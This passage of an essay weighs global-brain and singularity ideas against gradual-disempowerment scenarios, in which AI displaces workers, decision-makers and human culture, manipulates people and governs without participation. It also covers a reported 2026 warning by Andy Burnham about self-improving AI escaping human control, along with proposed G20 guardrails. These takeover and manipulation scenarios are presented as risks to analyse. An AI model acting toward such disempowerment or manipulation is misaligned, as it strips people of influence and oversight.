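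Žižek's argument applies to a complete merging of minds, which is only one possible form of a global brain. Wikipedia, for example, keeps its editors' minds separate. Heylighen (2007) predicts direct links between brains and the Web, but his main example is a person who thinks that it is time to go home and finds that a cab is on its way, already paid for. Such a link would not merge the person's mind with anyone else's, but it would remove the pause between having a thought and acting on it, when people often change their minds.

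### Slow change is not necessarily safe

Many people find a gradual, networked change less alarming than a machine that becomes superintelligent within days, because gradual change seems to leave time to correct mistakes. Jan Kulveit and colleagues dispute this in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Jedlička, who criticises their scenario, describes it as one in which people lose influence without any sudden takeover. In the economy, AI replaces workers and then decision-makers. In culture, AI-generated material crowds out what humans produce and may manipulate people. In politics, an efficient AI bureaucracy governs without democratic participation. At some point the loss of influence becomes practically irreversible.

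The scenario is plausible because institutions have served people partly out of need. A state that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, but one that could live on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to do so. In 1993, Vinge quoted the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler making a similar point about very powerful technology, that governments might decide they no longer needed citizens.

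A steady decline can also be hard to notice. If people lost 5 per cent of their remaining influence every year, they would have about half of it left after fourteen years and a tenth after forty-five. No single year would look like a break in history, and each year they would have less power to reverse the trend. This is a serious objection to any version of the global brain in which AI systems gradually take over the thinking, because humans would still be part of the network but would have little say in it.

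Jedlička replies that people would resist such a drift. He also examines a 2025 scenario by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption accumulate until society collapses. He says that every feedback loop in both scenarios makes matters worse, and that none represents people who notice what is happening and resist. He considers this unrealistic because people have often fought over new technology.

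Resistance works best while people still have something that others need. Studios negotiated with striking writers in 2023 because they still needed the writers. If AI could write the scripts, a strike would save the studios money. Jedlička's reply is therefore convincing about the early stages of disempowerment but weaker about the later ones.

Heylighen lists a conservative backlash among the dangers because it could keep people from reaching Eden, but Jedlička counts on the same resistance, which would be a safeguard if Eden were a trap.

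### Can a historical trend be good or bad?

The general singularity is the hardest version to judge, because it is defined only as a break after which past trends stop being a guide. Kurzweil calls his future period of rapid change neither utopian nor dystopian, and earlier breaks had mixed effects. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people, but many surviving labourers earned higher wages. Industrialisation made factory towns miserable for a time, and later helped people live more than twice as long.

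A break in the trend can even be the better outcome. If population had kept following von Foerster's formula, there would have been 179 billion people by mid-November 2025.

Judging whether a break is good requires knowing what it would bring, to whom, and what would happen otherwise. If the future after the break is completely unpredictable, as the strict claim holds, nobody can know these things in advance. People would then have no grounds for hope or fear, though their attitudes to risk would still differ. A man with an incurable illness might reasonably welcome an unknown future that a healthy woman with young children would refuse.

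Asking who steers a trend is also misleading, because a trend is only a pattern in what many people do. Jedlička accuses writers on AI of *technological determinism*, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers an image from the military historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. People therefore choose twice, when they invent something and when they use it. The first chemists who made poison gas and the generals who released it made separate decisions, and one can blame either without judging the growth of chemistry. On this view, we should morally judge the decisions that make up a trend, and the trend itself is good or bad only as a summary of them.

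### Burnham's tipping point

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world could be approaching a moment when AI development involved few humans or none. He called this a "dangerous tipping point" because AI could then improve itself without human direction in ways that people might not understand or control, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute briefed him on the risks. It said that current safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

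The official announcement does not use the word "singularity", but it describes Good's intelligence explosion, so it is a warning about the technological singularity and one route to it in particular. Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on four "guardrails" in 2027, in what he calls a Manchester Compact. These guardrails would be much easier to apply to a self-improving machine than to a global brain.

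| Guardrail | Applied to a self-improving AI | Applied to a global brain |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | The developer can try to shut it down | Nobody can shut down the whole network |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | The developer can study the system directly | No developer can see how all the systems interact |
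| Independent experts check how developers manage the risks | Experts can test the system before its release | Tests of each part can miss what the parts do together |
| AI serves science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get it | The developer can restrict access | Many owners would have to restrict access together |

The right-hand column is close to Schneider's worry about interacting systems, and to the complaint of Evans and colleagues about policies that assume a single machine. The guardrails would not apply to a general singularity without AI, such as a sudden change in energy or medicine. They could, however, help with dangers that are not singularities, such as cyberattacks that steal or damage a ministry's data, which do not require superintelligence. Burnham also discussed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions in which the attackers had apparently used AI tools.

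Burnham's plan at least responds to Vinge's claim that a law against dangerous machines only ensures somebody else builds them first. The G20 includes the United States, China and the European Union, so an agreement among its members would cover most of the countries that could build such a machine. But the members would have to keep to it, and so far Burnham is asking for shared principles rather than a ban.

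Burnham says that elected governments serving the public should shape the future of AI, but Last would probably see a risk in that. In the extract on the P2P Foundation's website, he rejects a "Global State" and cites as an example a 2015 presentation at the United Nations in which Bostrom discussed only existential risk. A few well-guarded laboratories may seem like the safest arrangement to someone who fears an intelligence explosion, but like the beginning of a dictatorship to someone who hopes for a global brain.

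The principle that "humans must always retain control" also does not specify which humans. Kurzweil's enhanced people might count as human, although nearly all their thinking would take place in machines. A country in which every AI system obeyed its owner would satisfy much of the first guardrail, even if the owners were a few hundred people and nobody else had any influence left.
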